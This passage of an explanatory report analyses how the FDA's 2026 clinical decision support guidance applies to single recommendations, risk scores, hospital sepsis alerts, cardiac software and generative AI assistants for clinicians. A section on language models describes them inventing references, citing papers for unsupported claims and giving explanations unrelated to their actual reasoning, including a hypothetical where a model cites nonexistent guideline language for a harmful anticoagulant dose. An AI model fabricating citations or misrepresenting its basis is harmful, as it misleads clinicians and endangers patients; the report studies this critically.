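Under the first two criteria, the FDA's treatment of genetic data depends on both the relevance of the variants and the form of the data. The agency objects to variants without "established relevance." It does allow software to list approved drugs based on mutation results that a clinician enters from an FDA-authorized lung cancer test. But it treats a raw file of genetic variants as a pattern, so software that analyzes one fails the first criterion even if researchers understand the variants well.

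The FDA now states that vital signs from separate clinical visits generally do not form a pattern by themselves. The cardiovascular software could therefore probably use blood pressure readings from several appointments, but not a continuous recording.

### Who decides that only one option is appropriate

The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", as both Covington and Arnold & Porter point out. The FDA's wording can also be read two ways. The policy applies if "only one option is clinically appropriate", but the FDA introduces its examples as software that provides "only one recommendation that is clinically appropriate", which could also describe software that picks one of several appropriate options.

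Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* argues for the strict view that the FDA still expects software to list the appropriate options, and accepts a single recommendation only when there is just one. This reading fits the policy's wording better, and a company would be unwise to assume anything looser.

But some of the examples don't fit the strict view well. Doctors can often choose among several acceptable antibiotics. The cognitive-impairment software factors in the patient's preferences, which would hardly matter if only one plan were suitable. Two competent doctors might also disagree about whether to refer a patient with chronic back pain to a surgeon.

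The diagnosis example is more careful. That software can show one or several possible diagnoses, depending on the patient, and it shows a single diagnosis only when the others are "highly improbable". This is the closest the FDA comes to a definition, but the agency gives no figure, and probability alone may be the wrong test. If the software estimates a 97% chance that a patient's weight loss has a harmless cause and a 3% chance that the cause is cancer, most doctors would still want to see cancer listed, even though it is improbable.

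The company makes the initial decision about whether only one option exists, as it does with device status generally. Hardian Health asks how companies are supposed to justify that decision. The best evidence would probably be a current clinical guideline that recommends a single treatment for that kind of patient. If the guideline gives alternatives, showing them is the safer design.

A single recommendation also makes it harder for a doctor to notice that the software has wrongly ruled out the best drug. She may catch the mistake if that drug appears third on a list, but if the software shows only a different drug, she may never think of the better one. The FDA recommends that software explain the basis for its advice, but does not specifically ask for the options it rejected. A line such as "not drug B, because of the recorded penicillin allergy" would let the doctor catch an error in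 the allergy record.

### Risk scores

Two of the FDA's examples, on cardiovascular events and lung transplants, produce a risk estimate. It is hard to see how the policy's condition applies to them. A 12% risk of a heart attack is not an option a doctor can choose, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is the only appropriate one. Two reputable calculators may also give different figures for the same patient.

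The FDA may mean that risk software naturally gives one figure and that a list would be pointless. If so, nearly every risk score would meet the condition, and only the other criteria would limit the policy.

This would be a big change from 2022. The FDA's *Your Clinical Decision Support Software*, a one-page graphic about the old guidance, lists risk scores and probabilities of disease as examples of device software. The agency has now deleted the sentence in the guidance that classified them this way. However, Gonzalez and Newberger note that the agency does not say risk scores can meet the third criterion.

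A company with a different risk score therefore has to reason from the examples. Software that predicts kidney failure within five years from ordinary laboratory results, for a doctor to consider, is much like the cardiovascular example, so it is probably covered. Gonzalez and Newberger ask how short the prediction period can be before the FDA objects, but the guidance doesn't specify a limit.

These scores can affect serious decisions even when there is no emergency. If the lung-transplant software overstates the risk of death, a patient might turn down an operation that would have helped him. The FDA recommends that companies describe their validation studies so that clinicians can judge how well the software works for their patients, but the agency doesn't check those studies before the software goes on sale. Gonzalez and Newberger warn that risk scores without proper validation may endanger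 patients.

### The argument that Congress never excluded single recommendations

Critics of the 2022 guidance argued that the FDA had no authority to insist on a list. The statute refers to "recommendations" but does not explicitly require software to give more than one at a time. In ordinary English, someone who asks a colleague for recommendations will usually accept just one.

The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to withdraw the guidance. According to MedTech Dive, the coalition wanted the agency to clarify that software can recommend a single diagnosis or treatment pathway. RAPS reports that it also accused the FDA of violating the Cures Act and of trying to regulate clinical practice, which is outside the agency's authority. The coalition's lawyer, Bradley Merrill Thompson, objected to the idea that "mere software can 'direct'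 doctors", in comments reproduced by his firm, Epstein Becker Green. Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, filed a second petition on First Amendment grounds, according to BioWorld.

Senator Cassidy made the statutory argument in an April 2024 letter to the FDA, published by the Senate HELP Committee (2024). He wrote that the agency had ignored a congressional directive, and he asked what evidence of automation bias it had reviewed, including any reports of patient harm. He also complained that the FDA had expanded its authority without showing that the software was reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, which is the finding the Secretary must make to end an exclusion by formal order.

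Cassidy returned to the subject in the Senate HELP Committee's *Patients and Families First*, released on 17 February 2026 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Senate HELP chair proposes reforms to FDA's regulatory framework*). The report describes the 2022 guidance as conflicting with the statute. It is milder about the January revision, calling only for the FDA to stay within the limits Congress set.

The FDA says a recommendation leaves the decision to the clinician and a directive does not. Its critics largely accept that distinction. Cassidy's letter describes the exclusion as covering software that "supplements and does not direct" a provider's care, and the American Hospital Association agrees that the FDA keeps authority over software that replaces a clinician's decision-making. The disagreement is about whether giving one answer amounts to directing the doctor. Covington believes the FDA also relied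 on the plural in "recommendations", although the agency gave automation bias as its reason in 2022.

The critics have the better argument on this point. "Consider drug A" leaves a doctor free to refuse, just as a list does, and Congress dealt with excessive reliance separately, in the fourth criterion. Sidley goes too far, though, in arguing that Congress can't have thought automation bias disqualifying, since all decision-support software involves automation. Congress could accept automation and still want to limit how much doctors rely on it.

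In 2026, the FDA weakened its case that software giving a single output fails the third criterion. It moved its discussion of automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth and deleted the claim that a single output may make the bias more likely. The FDA still holds this position, but now supports it only by asserting that single outputs are not recommendations.

### What the legal difference means for a company

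Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear why the FDA promised enforcement discretion instead of changing its reading of the third criterion. They note that the outcome for developers is the same, but that the agency can withdraw that discretion if it sees a need.

A new reading of the statute would have been only somewhat safer for companies, because the FDA would have put that in guidance too and could have revised it later. But to reverse it, the agency would have had to argue that it had misread the statute, whereas it can end the present policy just by changing its enforcement priorities. Meanwhile, if an investor or a hospital asks whether the software is a medical device, the company has to explain that the FDA thinks it is but doesn't intend to act on that. The company can still argue that the statute excludes its product, but that would contradict the agency's published view.

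On a strict reading, the protection also depends on changes in medicine that the company doesn't control. If the FDA approves a second drug for a condition, or a new guideline accepts an older drug, two options may become appropriate. Software that still recommends only the first drug could then lose its protection, even if its code hasn't changed.

A company is still in a stronger legal position if its software offers a list of options, because such software is not a device when it meets the other criteria. A cautious company therefore has some reason to add a second option, even a poor one. This is a weaker form of the incentive Makary complained about at CES.

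Representative Balderson's draft bill would remove that incentive where only one option is clinically appropriate. The bill calls its change to the third criterion a "clarification", which suggests that its drafters think existing law already covers single recommendations. But the bill would add the words "clinically appropriate" to the statute, and unless Congress defines them, the courts may have to decide what they mean.

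## Hospital alerts for sepsis and other emergencies

Sepsis is an overwhelming reaction to infection that damages tissue and can shut down organs. At least 1.7 million US adults develop it each year, and at least 350,000 of them die during their hospital stay, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. Many hospitals run software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff when sepsis looks likely.

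This software remains subject to FDA oversight after the January 2026 revision. The agency still lists an alarm for "a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis" among its examples of devices.

Emergency software can lose the Cures Act exclusion in two main ways. If it reads many measurements taken close together, the FDA may consider them a "pattern", which the first criterion forbids as an input. If a doctor has to act on the alert quickly, the FDA assumes she has no time to check the software's reasoning, and the fourth criterion requires that she be able to check it.

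### When measurements become a pattern

The FDA interprets "pattern" as "multiple, sequential, or repeated measurements" of a signal or from a system that acquires signals, such as a sensor. A single laboratory glucose result is ordinary medical information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. The agency acknowledges "a continuum" between the two and gives examples instead of a cutoff.

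| What the software reads | Does the FDA treat it as a pattern? |
|---|---|
| One laboratory glucose result | No |
| Glucose monitor readings every 30 minutes | Yes |
| Hourly oxygen saturation and heart rate | Yes |
| Five heartbeat intervals in a row | Yes |
| Repeated troponin tests over 24 hours | Yes |
| Daily results of a basic metabolic panel (a routine blood test) | No |
| Daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure from a wearable | Apparently not |

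The last row is an inference. The FDA tells readers to assume that an example meets each criterion unless the agency says otherwise, and it says the software in that row fails only the third and fourth criteria.

Software that interprets five heartbeat intervals, which take about five seconds to record, is a device even if it only points out a possible irregularity and recommends more tests. The FDA's reason is the sampling frequency, so the spacing of the measurements seems to matter more than their number. A week of daily blood tests produces more results but is still acceptable input for non-device software.

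The troponin example is harder to justify. Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Each lab result would be medical information on its own, and a doctor can read a few of them herself. The same is true of hourly oxygen readings in a patient's chart, which are much easier to check than a raw heart tracing.

The FDA's cutoff therefore falls somewhere between hourly and daily. The FDA generally accepts vital signs from "discrete clinical encounters", but it doesn't say whether each round counts as one when nurses record a patient's vital signs every four hours. A company could avoid this uncertainty by using only daily results, but its software would then detect sepsis later. The software would still be subject to the rule on urgency.

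### Urgent decisions and the January correction

Software used with digoxin, a heart drug, can support either urgent or non-urgent decisions, and the FDA treats the two differently. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin is among the FDA's examples of software that is not a device, provided the doctor can review the basis for the warning. Software that estimates whether a patient already has digoxin poisoning, and recommends the antidote if the risk is high, is a device. Either could save a life, but a doctor writing a prescription usually has time to look something up.

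The FDA's 2022 guidance addressed urgency under the third criterion, which concerns recommendations. The agency defended its positions in January 2025, when it rejected a citizen petition against the guidance, according to the National Law Review. In January 2026 it removed most of the language on urgency from the third criterion and relied on the fourth instead.

The FDA's text of 6 January still tied urgency to the third criterion in at least one place, possibly by oversight, according to another article in the National Law Review. The FDA deleted the leftover references, on two pages, when it reissued the document on 29 January under its Level 2 procedure. In their March webinar, Faruq and Deoras confirmed that urgency still counts under the fourth criterion.

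The result for a sepsis alarm stayed the same. Covington concludes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions hasn't changed and notes that the agency still hasn't explained which decisions are "time-critical".

The move does have a legal consequence, though, because the FDA's new tolerance for single recommendations covers software that fails only the third criterion. If urgency had counted only under that criterion, a company could have argued that its sepsis alarm qualified for the same leniency. An urgent alarm now also fails the fourth criterion, so a company can't make that argument.

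Companies can instead argue that their software meets the fourth criterion, which is about whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA accepts any approach that makes this possible. A company could test whether nurses and doctors have time to read a short explanation before acting.

Clinicians might have time to review a sepsis alert before acting on it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a 4% increase in mortality for each hour of delay in treatment, which is a strong reason to hurry but leaves a few minutes to look at the chart. The FDA's assumption that clinicians lack time for review is more convincing for an alarm about a heart attack in progress. Even so, a company that relied on a test showing that clinicians had time to review its sepsis alerts would be taking a risk, because the FDA's own sepsis example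 assumes otherwise.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to hospitals, and its sepsis model runs inside that software. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that more than half of US hospitals use the model.

Researchers usually grade such models by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

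In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019. The model scored 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 listed on Epic's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The researchers sensibly excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened, since those may be correct but come too late to help.

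One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful (Michigan Medicine, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Malcom reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of 922,754 patients and found an overall score of 0.65.

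Those numbers are now mostly out of date. In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which trains on each hospital's own patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2026, covered 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. When TechTarget asked about the meta-analysis for its article *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic cited this study and pointed out that the older research largely concerned its first-generation models.

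That is a fair reply, and the improvement looks substantial. But the 2026 study also found that the new version sent staff a great many alerts, most of them false, and that results varied widely between institutions. The new version also uses data on which drugs a patient has received. This can raise its score partly because those drugs can indicate that a doctor already suspects an infection, so the timing of its alerts matters as much as the AUROC.

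### Sepsis tools with FDA authorization

The FDA has authorized at least two AI tools for sepsis. The first was Sepsis ImmunoScore, from Prenosis, in April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Authorizes First AI-Enabled Test to Predict Sepsis* (2024). It is for patients whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. It makes a single prediction from up to 22 pieces of data and assigns the patient to one of four risk levels. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* reports an AUROC of 0.81 in hospitals outside the development group. In those hospitals, none of the patients in the lowest risk level died during their stay, compared with 18.2% in the highest.

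On 30 April 2026 the FDA cleared a tool from Bayesian Health that works more like Epic's. It monitors every adult patient, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, and updates its prediction within an hour of new data. It uses 115 pieces of data from the patient's record and displays a "Sepsis Risk High" flag with a summary of the factors that may have contributed.

Bayesian tested it on 7,732 hospital visits, of which 233 involved sepsis. The tool flagged 185 of these, or 79.4%, within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis and did not flag the other 48 within that time. It also flagged 784 of the 7,499 visits without sepsis, or about 10%.

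False alarms greatly outnumbered correct ones even with that seemingly modest error rate, because only 3% of the visits involved sepsis. The tool raised 1,895 flags, and one patient can trigger several. Only 221 of the flags, or 11.7%, were raised at about the right time for a patient with sepsis.

The tool also missed the target Bayesian had set for detecting sepsis. The low end of the margin of error for its detection rate was supposed to be above 80%, but it was 74.2%. The FDA cleared the tool anyway because of its overall performance. That may have been the right decision, but it shows that a cleared product may not have met the standard its maker set in advance. Clearance does give hospitals published error rates to compare with their own.

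### Automation bias and false alarms

The FDA cites automation bias to justify its rule on urgency, and its guidance distinguishes two kinds of error. A doctor makes an error of commission if she gives antibiotics because of a false sepsis alarm that she should have questioned, and an error of omission if she overlooks a septic patient because no alarm went off. The FDA says urgency makes the bias worse by leaving less time to consider other information.

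The agency still cites only M. L. Cummings's 2004 aerospace paper. Cooley objects that the paper predates the widespread use of smartphones and that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work. The paper's age is a weak objection, since people haven't obviously become less trusting of computers. A stronger objection is that a single aerospace paper can't establish how often hospital staff over-rely on alerts, or whether they do so more often under a deadline.

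The sepsis alert results suggest that the opposite problem deserves equal attention. Staff may learn to dismiss alerts if about seven of every eight are false, as in Bayesian's test. The 2026 study of Epic's second version recommended ways to silence alerts to reduce the burden.

CIDRAP describes a 2022 study of the Bayesian system, covering more than 764,000 patient visits, in which patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die in the hospital when clinicians acted on its alerts. Some of that difference may come from the patients themselves, because clinicians may respond faster to some kinds of cases than to others, but the result is still a reason to worry about ignored alerts.

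Regulation addresses over-reliance, but not very thoroughly. When the FDA reviewed Viz HCM, the electrocardiogram software that Apple later used as its comparison for clearance, it listed "overreliance on device output" as a risk. The evidence on this point in the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* is a usability test with 16 clinicians. All of them understood that they should not use the software to make a diagnosis, but a warning is easier to understand in a test than to remember at the end of a night shift.

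### Whether the FDA has regulated hospitals' own tools

The FDA has officially regulated sepsis alarms all along, but the most widely used one, Epic's, seems to have spread without the agency's permission. Epic's model was running at Michigan Medicine by 2018, about six years before the FDA authorized what Akin Gump calls the first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis. In BioSpace's *Bayesian Health Receives First Ever FDA Clearance for Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, Bayesian describes its 2026 clearance as the first for continuous AI sepsis monitoring. If that is right, Epic's second version had no such clearance by then either.

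Some hospitals also build their own tools, such as Duke Health's Sepsis Watch. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool had an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960 in the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health, which is better than most of the results for Epic's model. The four criteria contain no exception for software that a hospital writes itself, so on the FDA's reading this kind of alarm is also a device.

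Acting against these tools now would be awkward for the FDA because more than half of US hospitals would have to switch off a system that their staff use every day, which might delay treatment for some patients. But if the agency doesn't act, companies like Bayesian bear the cost of clearance while competing with products that didn't go through it. Bayesian did have a financial reason to apply, because it expected clearance to help hospitals qualify for extra Medicare payments from October 2026.

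A hospital therefore can't assume that the FDA has reviewed its sepsis software just because the guidance classifies such software as a device. It may have to test the alerts on its own patients, as the 2026 study of Epic's model recommends.

### Where the line falls for heart disease

The FDA leaves alone software that predicts future cardiovascular events from routine information, but it regulates software that uses daily readings, such as those from a wearable, to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need to be hospitalized. According to the FDA, the heart-failure software gives a specific output and supports time-critical decisions.

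The FDA doesn't specify how far ahead the heart-failure software predicts. The decision is clearly urgent if the software predicts that a patient will probably be hospitalized tomorrow, but a doctor with a month's notice could spend an hour studying the reasons and call the patient the next morning.

The distinction could be defended on the grounds that heart-failure patients are already ill and a doctor who monitors them daily presumably intends to respond quickly when something changes, while a long-range risk score mainly helps with planning. This is reasonable, but it makes urgency depend on how doctors use the output, and the FDA hasn't said so. The only prediction periods in the FDA's examples are the next 24 hours, which is too urgent, and 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, which are not. A month's notice falls between 24 hours and 90 days, so its status is unclear.

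The FDA also regulates some non-urgent heart software as a medical device. *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026) reports that a final order placing "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software" in class II took effect on 11 September 2026. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists the order under 10 September. The order covers software that uses non-invasive measurements from routine care to suggest that a patient may have a particular heart or circulatory condition and needs more tests, but not software for detecting irregular heart rhythms.

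The order changed little for companies because the classification, which resulted from Viz.ai's application for Viz HCM, had applied since August 2023. Viz HCM looks for a heart-muscle disease in electrocardiograms, which the FDA treats as patterns. In its main test, it detected 68.4% of people with the disease and wrongly flagged 0.9% of those without it. But the disease is rare. If it affects one person in 500, only about 14% of flags would be correct. The FDA accepted this because the follow-up tests carry little risk and the disease is hard to diagnose.

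Makers of such software must test it on real-world data from at least three geographically diverse sites that they did not use for training. They must also report its accuracy for different patient groups and warn users not to skip further tests just because the software didn't flag a patient. Under the FDA's current policy, the maker of a cardiovascular risk calculator that uses only routine information doesn't have to do any of this, although a falsely low score could also lead a doctor to skip a test.

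## Generative AI assistants for clinicians

A doctor can ask a generative AI assistant almost any medical question, from the dose of a drug to the next test for a particular patient, whereas a sepsis alarm checks for only one condition. Most of these assistants rely on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write plausible replies.

Whether such software can be Non-Device CDS depends mainly on the fourth criterion, which requires that doctors be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves. At the FDA's webinar in March 2026, Deoras said that software with a language model "may meet this criterion" if it sufficiently enables that review. So using a language model doesn't automatically disqualify software, but his answer mostly restates the criterion.

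The FDA's decision-support guidance mentions AI only in passing, giving "AI/ML techniques" as one example of a method that a company might describe to users. Covington notes that the agency does not directly address chatbots for clinicians, or AI that writes referral letters or renews prescriptions. The FDA released a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026, but the paper proposed no policy changes, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

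### What clinicians ask OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence is a free service that answers clinicians' questions in prose, with citations to the medical literature. Researchers led by Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital studied how 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used it, and published the results in JAMA on 15 October 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Users asked 270 million questions over that period.

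By its own count, OpenEvidence handled about 18 million "clinical consultations" in December 2025, up from about 3 million a month a year earlier. Its chief executive, Nadler, told MedCity News (2026) that the figure had passed 20 million a month by February.

In the JAMA study, just over half of the questions concerned clinical decisions. Iamedicale's *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on the study for Swiss doctors, reports that 33.1% were about treatment and 13.9% about diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field. This is natural, since a cardiologist rarely needs to look up basic cardiology, but it means doctors often use the tool on subjects where they are least likely to notice a wrong answer.

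The researchers did not measure whether the answers were correct or whether patients did better. Three of them work for OpenEvidence, and JAMA's publisher licenses content to the company. According to Iamedicale, most published evaluations of these tools use diagnostic cases or exam questions. The tools' reliability for choosing a treatment or dose, which is what doctors mostly want from them, is therefore largely unknown.

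### What OpenEvidence says it is for

OpenEvidence's *Terms of Use* (2025) state that the service is for "educational and informational purposes only" and is not intended to diagnose, "to recommend a particular product or therapy", or to replace a clinician's judgment.

OpenEvidence's marketing makes bolder claims. In its app store listing, the company calls the product "Clinical Decision Support for Healthcare Professionals" and promises answers "at the point of care". Promotional text on the Massachusetts Medical Society's *MMS Corporate Supporter* page describes clinicians using it to make "high-stakes clinical decisions".

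As in the WHOOP case, the advertising could outweigh the disclaimer, since it would be hard for OpenEvidence to argue that a product it advertises as clinical decision support is only educational. But decision-support software isn't necessarily a device. One of the FDA's examples of software that meets the first three criteria matches a patient's medical information to peer-reviewed publications on related topics, which is close to what OpenEvidence does. The company's better argument is therefore that its product meets all four criteria.

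The listing also says users need a National Provider Identifier, the number US clinicians use for billing. This requirement helps with the third criterion, because software that advises patients fails it. Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't formally require such a check, but that the check is useful evidence of the company's intended users.

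### What a doctor needs for an independent review

The FDA makes four recommendations for meeting the fourth criterion. The company can follow the first three in the software or its labeling, but the fourth recommendation concerns the software's output.

1. State what the software is for, which clinicians should use it and for which patients. The task must not be urgent.
2. Identify the medical information that the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality of data is necessary.
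3. Describe in plain language how the company developed and validated the algorithm. This includes the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, so that a doctor can judge whether the software is likely to work for her patients.
4. Show the relevant facts about the patient along with anything that is unknown, such as a missing or unexpected value.

The FDA made these recommendations easier to follow in January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger write that the 2022 version seemed to impose disclosure requirements that were "virtually impossible to meet", especially for companies that wanted to protect trade secrets. The FDA now accepts a summary of the method in detail suited to the user. It also wants companies to put the most important facts first to avoid information overload.

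The third recommendation is probably the hardest for a general assistant to meet. The FDA gives three worked examples of software that passes the fourth criterion, and each has a narrow task: listing treatments for kidney failure, ranking chemotherapy drugs, or suggesting follow-up for a patient with chronic lung disease. A company can test software like that and summarize the results on a page. OpenEvidence advertises coverage of 160 specialties and more than 1,000 diseases and therapeutic areas. An average score across all of them would be very little help to a pediatrician deciding whether to trust an answer about a newborn.

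The second recommendation is also awkward, because the main input is whatever the doctor types. If she asks about a drug dose and forgets to mention the patient's kidney function, the software needs to display a warning that the answer depends on it.

### Two tools that fail for lack of disclosure

The FDA also describes two programs that fail only the fourth criterion. Neither is urgent, and both offer the doctor a list of options.

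The first suggests follow-up after a woman's annual mammogram. It reads her medical record, including the radiologist's report, and never analyzes the image. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and gives doctors a summary of its performance. It still fails, for three reasons:

- The doctor can't tell which information the software took from the record or the report.
- She doesn't know whether the developer tested it on separate data, or how the cases varied by site, breast density, ethnicity and other important factors.
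- She can't see which variables most influenced the recommendations.

The second ranks treatments for depression by searching a database of clinical studies. It is very similar to the chemotherapy software that passes.

| What the doctor gets | Chemotherapy software (passes) | Depression software (fails) |
|---|---|---|
| A clear statement of purpose, users and patients | Yes | Yes |
| The patient information that the software used | Yes | Yes |
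| Full reports of the studies | Yes | No |
| The studies that best match this patient | Yes | No |
| Warnings and contraindications from the drug labeling | Yes | No |

The depression software could presumably pass if its maker added the missing material, without changing how it ranks the treatments. This is encouraging for companies like OpenEvidence, whose main selling point is that doctors can see the sources.

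The chemotherapy software also summarizes the strength of each study, including its size and whether it was randomized. In July 2026, OpenEvidence launched a similar feature called EvidenceGrade, which rates the quality of medical literature using GRADE, a standard framework for judging evidence. *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes the ratings as appearing in real time. A doctor can use them to identify a weak study, but she still has to check that the study supports the sentence that cites it.

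### Drafting a radiology report

The FDA's examples of single-recommendation software that it does not actively regulate include a program that drafts part of a radiology report. Suppose a radiologist examines a chest scan and dictates that the right lung has a small new nodule. The software turns her findings into a short summary and recommends a follow-up scan, citing a clinical guideline. She then reviews, edits and signs the report.

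The software passes the first criterion because it reads the radiologist's words and does not analyze the scan. It passes the second because a radiologist's findings and a clinical guideline both count as medical information. It fails the third under the FDA's interpretation because it makes a specific diagnostic recommendation. The fourth is easier to meet than for most software because the radiologist checking the summary has just looked at the scan.

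Three changes would bring the software back under FDA oversight:

- It measures the nodule on the scan. Faruq and Deoras confirm that software which analyzes the image fails the first criterion, even if the radiologist still signs the report.
- It bases its recommendation on information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. This version fails the second criterion.
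- It helps with an emergency. In another of the FDA's examples, software uses a radiologist's written score from the head scan of a suspected stroke patient to decide whether she should get a particular drug. It never analyzes the scan, but it is a device because the decision is urgent.

The rule on sources could cause problems for language models well beyond radiology. A general model has learned from textbooks, journals and ordinary web pages, and its developer usually can't show which of them produced a given sentence. Read strictly, a recommendation that comes only from the model's training would not meet the rule. A company can reduce the problem by having the software search a fixed collection of guidelines and papers and base its answer on what it finds.

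Innolitics reads the example as a carve-out for products like Rad AI, which drafts summaries of this kind, but says the "jury is still out" on whether more advanced tools that use language models pass the fourth criterion. The FDA doesn't say what technique the software in its example uses. The agency assumes the software meets the fourth criterion, so a company with a language model still has to show that its own product does.

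### Software that writes the visit note

Many doctors now use ambient note-takers, which record conversations with patients and draft notes for the medical record. These tools may not need to meet the four criteria. According to Covington, the FDA has previously signaled that some software for "facilitat[ing] clinical documentation" is administrative support, which the Cures Act excludes separately. But the firm says the FDA's view of the full range of documentation tools remains unclear.

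If an AI note-taker also adds a likely diagnosis or suggests a prescription, that function is decision support and has to meet the four criteria like any other decision-support function. Innolitics makes the same distinction between software that only summarizes and software that also recommends next steps.

A note-taker also records the patient's voice, which some companies may be tempted to analyze. At the March webinar, Deoras took a question about software that makes mental health recommendations from voice characteristics in a short recording. He said that even if a peer-reviewed study had validated the recommendations, the software would likely fail the first two criteria because it analyzes a signal or pattern. So a note-taker that only writes down what the patient says is probably documentation software, but it would probably be a device if it also detected depression from the patient's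 voice.

Note-taking software is treated as clerical, so it falls under the administrative exclusion, which has no requirement like the fourth criterion. If the software leaves out a penicillin allergy and the doctor doesn't notice, the omission can mislead later doctors and distort the output of any decision-support software that reads the record.

### The argument that language models cannot qualify

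In *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a theoretical article on legal liability, Xu (2026) argues that language models fail the requirement for independent review in three ways.

The first concerns explanations. A language model calculates which piece of text is likely to come next, adds a piece, and repeats. If a doctor asks why it recommended a drug, it generates an explanation the same way, so the explanation may sound sensible without describing what led to the recommendation. On this view, the real basis is a long series of probabilities that no doctor could usefully inspect.

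The second problem is unreliable citations. Many clinical assistants search a collection of documents, then have the model write an answer from the passages they find. The model can still invent a reference, or cite a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't support. The unsupported claim is harder to catch, because the link works and the title looks right.

The third is hidden uncertainty. A model may have been close to recommending a different drug, but the doctor sees one confident answer.

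Xu gives the hypothetical case of an 82-year-old man who weighs 58 kg, has a creatinine level of 1.7 mg/dL (a measure of kidney function) and needs the blood thinner apixaban. The drug's label calls for a reduced dose of 2.5 mg twice a day for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: an age of 80 or over, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL or more. He meets all three. The model extracts his details correctly but recommends 5 mg, citing guideline language that doesn't exist. His busy doctor finds the explanation convincing and approves the dose, and the patient has a severe hemorrhage.

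The law firm Orrick is also doubtful. Its *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) says certain generative AI features can qualify if clinicians can understand and verify "the underlying logic and data inputs", but advises makers of "black-box large language models" to expect device oversight.

### The reply that doctors review evidence

The obvious reply is that the statute requires a doctor to be able to review the basis for a recommendation, which needn't include the mechanism that produced it. When a colleague recommends a drug, a doctor asks for the reasons and checks whether they hold up, though she can't inspect the colleague's brain. If an assistant quotes the apixaban label beside the patient's age, weight and creatinine, she can see in a few seconds which dose is right without knowing how the software found the label.

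The FDA's guidance mostly supports this. The agency asks for background information about the sources "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary", which suggests that complex or secret algorithms don't fail automatically. It also lists AI among the methods that a company can simply summarize.

But parts of the guidance favor Xu. The FDA says that knowing how the software applied its logic to the patient will help a doctor understand the basis for its recommendation, and one of its objections to the mammogram software was that doctors couldn't see the key variables. A language model can list the variables it supposedly relied on, but that list is also generated text. The company would need another way to show that the list is accurate, such as testing whether the recommendation changes when the patient's kidney function does.

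Xu's objection about explanations is therefore the weakest of the three, at least for software that bases its answers on documents the doctor can read. The objection about citations is much stronger, because it applies to the evidence that doctors are supposed to review. According to Iamedicale, the editorial published with the JAMA study made the similar point that a reference does not guarantee that the software has interpreted it correctly or that it applies to the patient.

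Nadler told MedCity News that clinicians appreciate OpenEvidence's partnerships with sources they already trust, such as JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine. A journal's reputation is a good reason to trust its papers but a weaker reason to trust a model's summary of them, and a famous journal's name may even make a doctor less likely to open the paper.

An assistant can make its advice easier to check by quoting the exact passage it relies on, with the date of the guideline, next to the patient's details. This design has a good claim to meet the fourth criterion. An assistant that gives a paragraph of advice followed by six references meets it only on a generous reading, because a doctor with ten minutes per patient won't read six papers.

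Companies could settle some of this by giving doctors a set of answers, some with citations that don't support the advice, and counting how many errors the doctors catch in the time they normally have. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability to show that their software meets the fourth criterion. When asked at the March webinar what evidence would be enough, Deoras said the agency had no specific recommendations but might request such information if it had doubts about a product.

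### One assistant, several legal answers

Each of the FDA's examples describes software with a fixed task. A chat assistant can be asked many kinds of questions, so its legal position may depend on what the doctor asks. The table applies the FDA's examples to four questions, assuming the assistant shows its sources clearly. The FDA itself has not applied them to a chat assistant this way.

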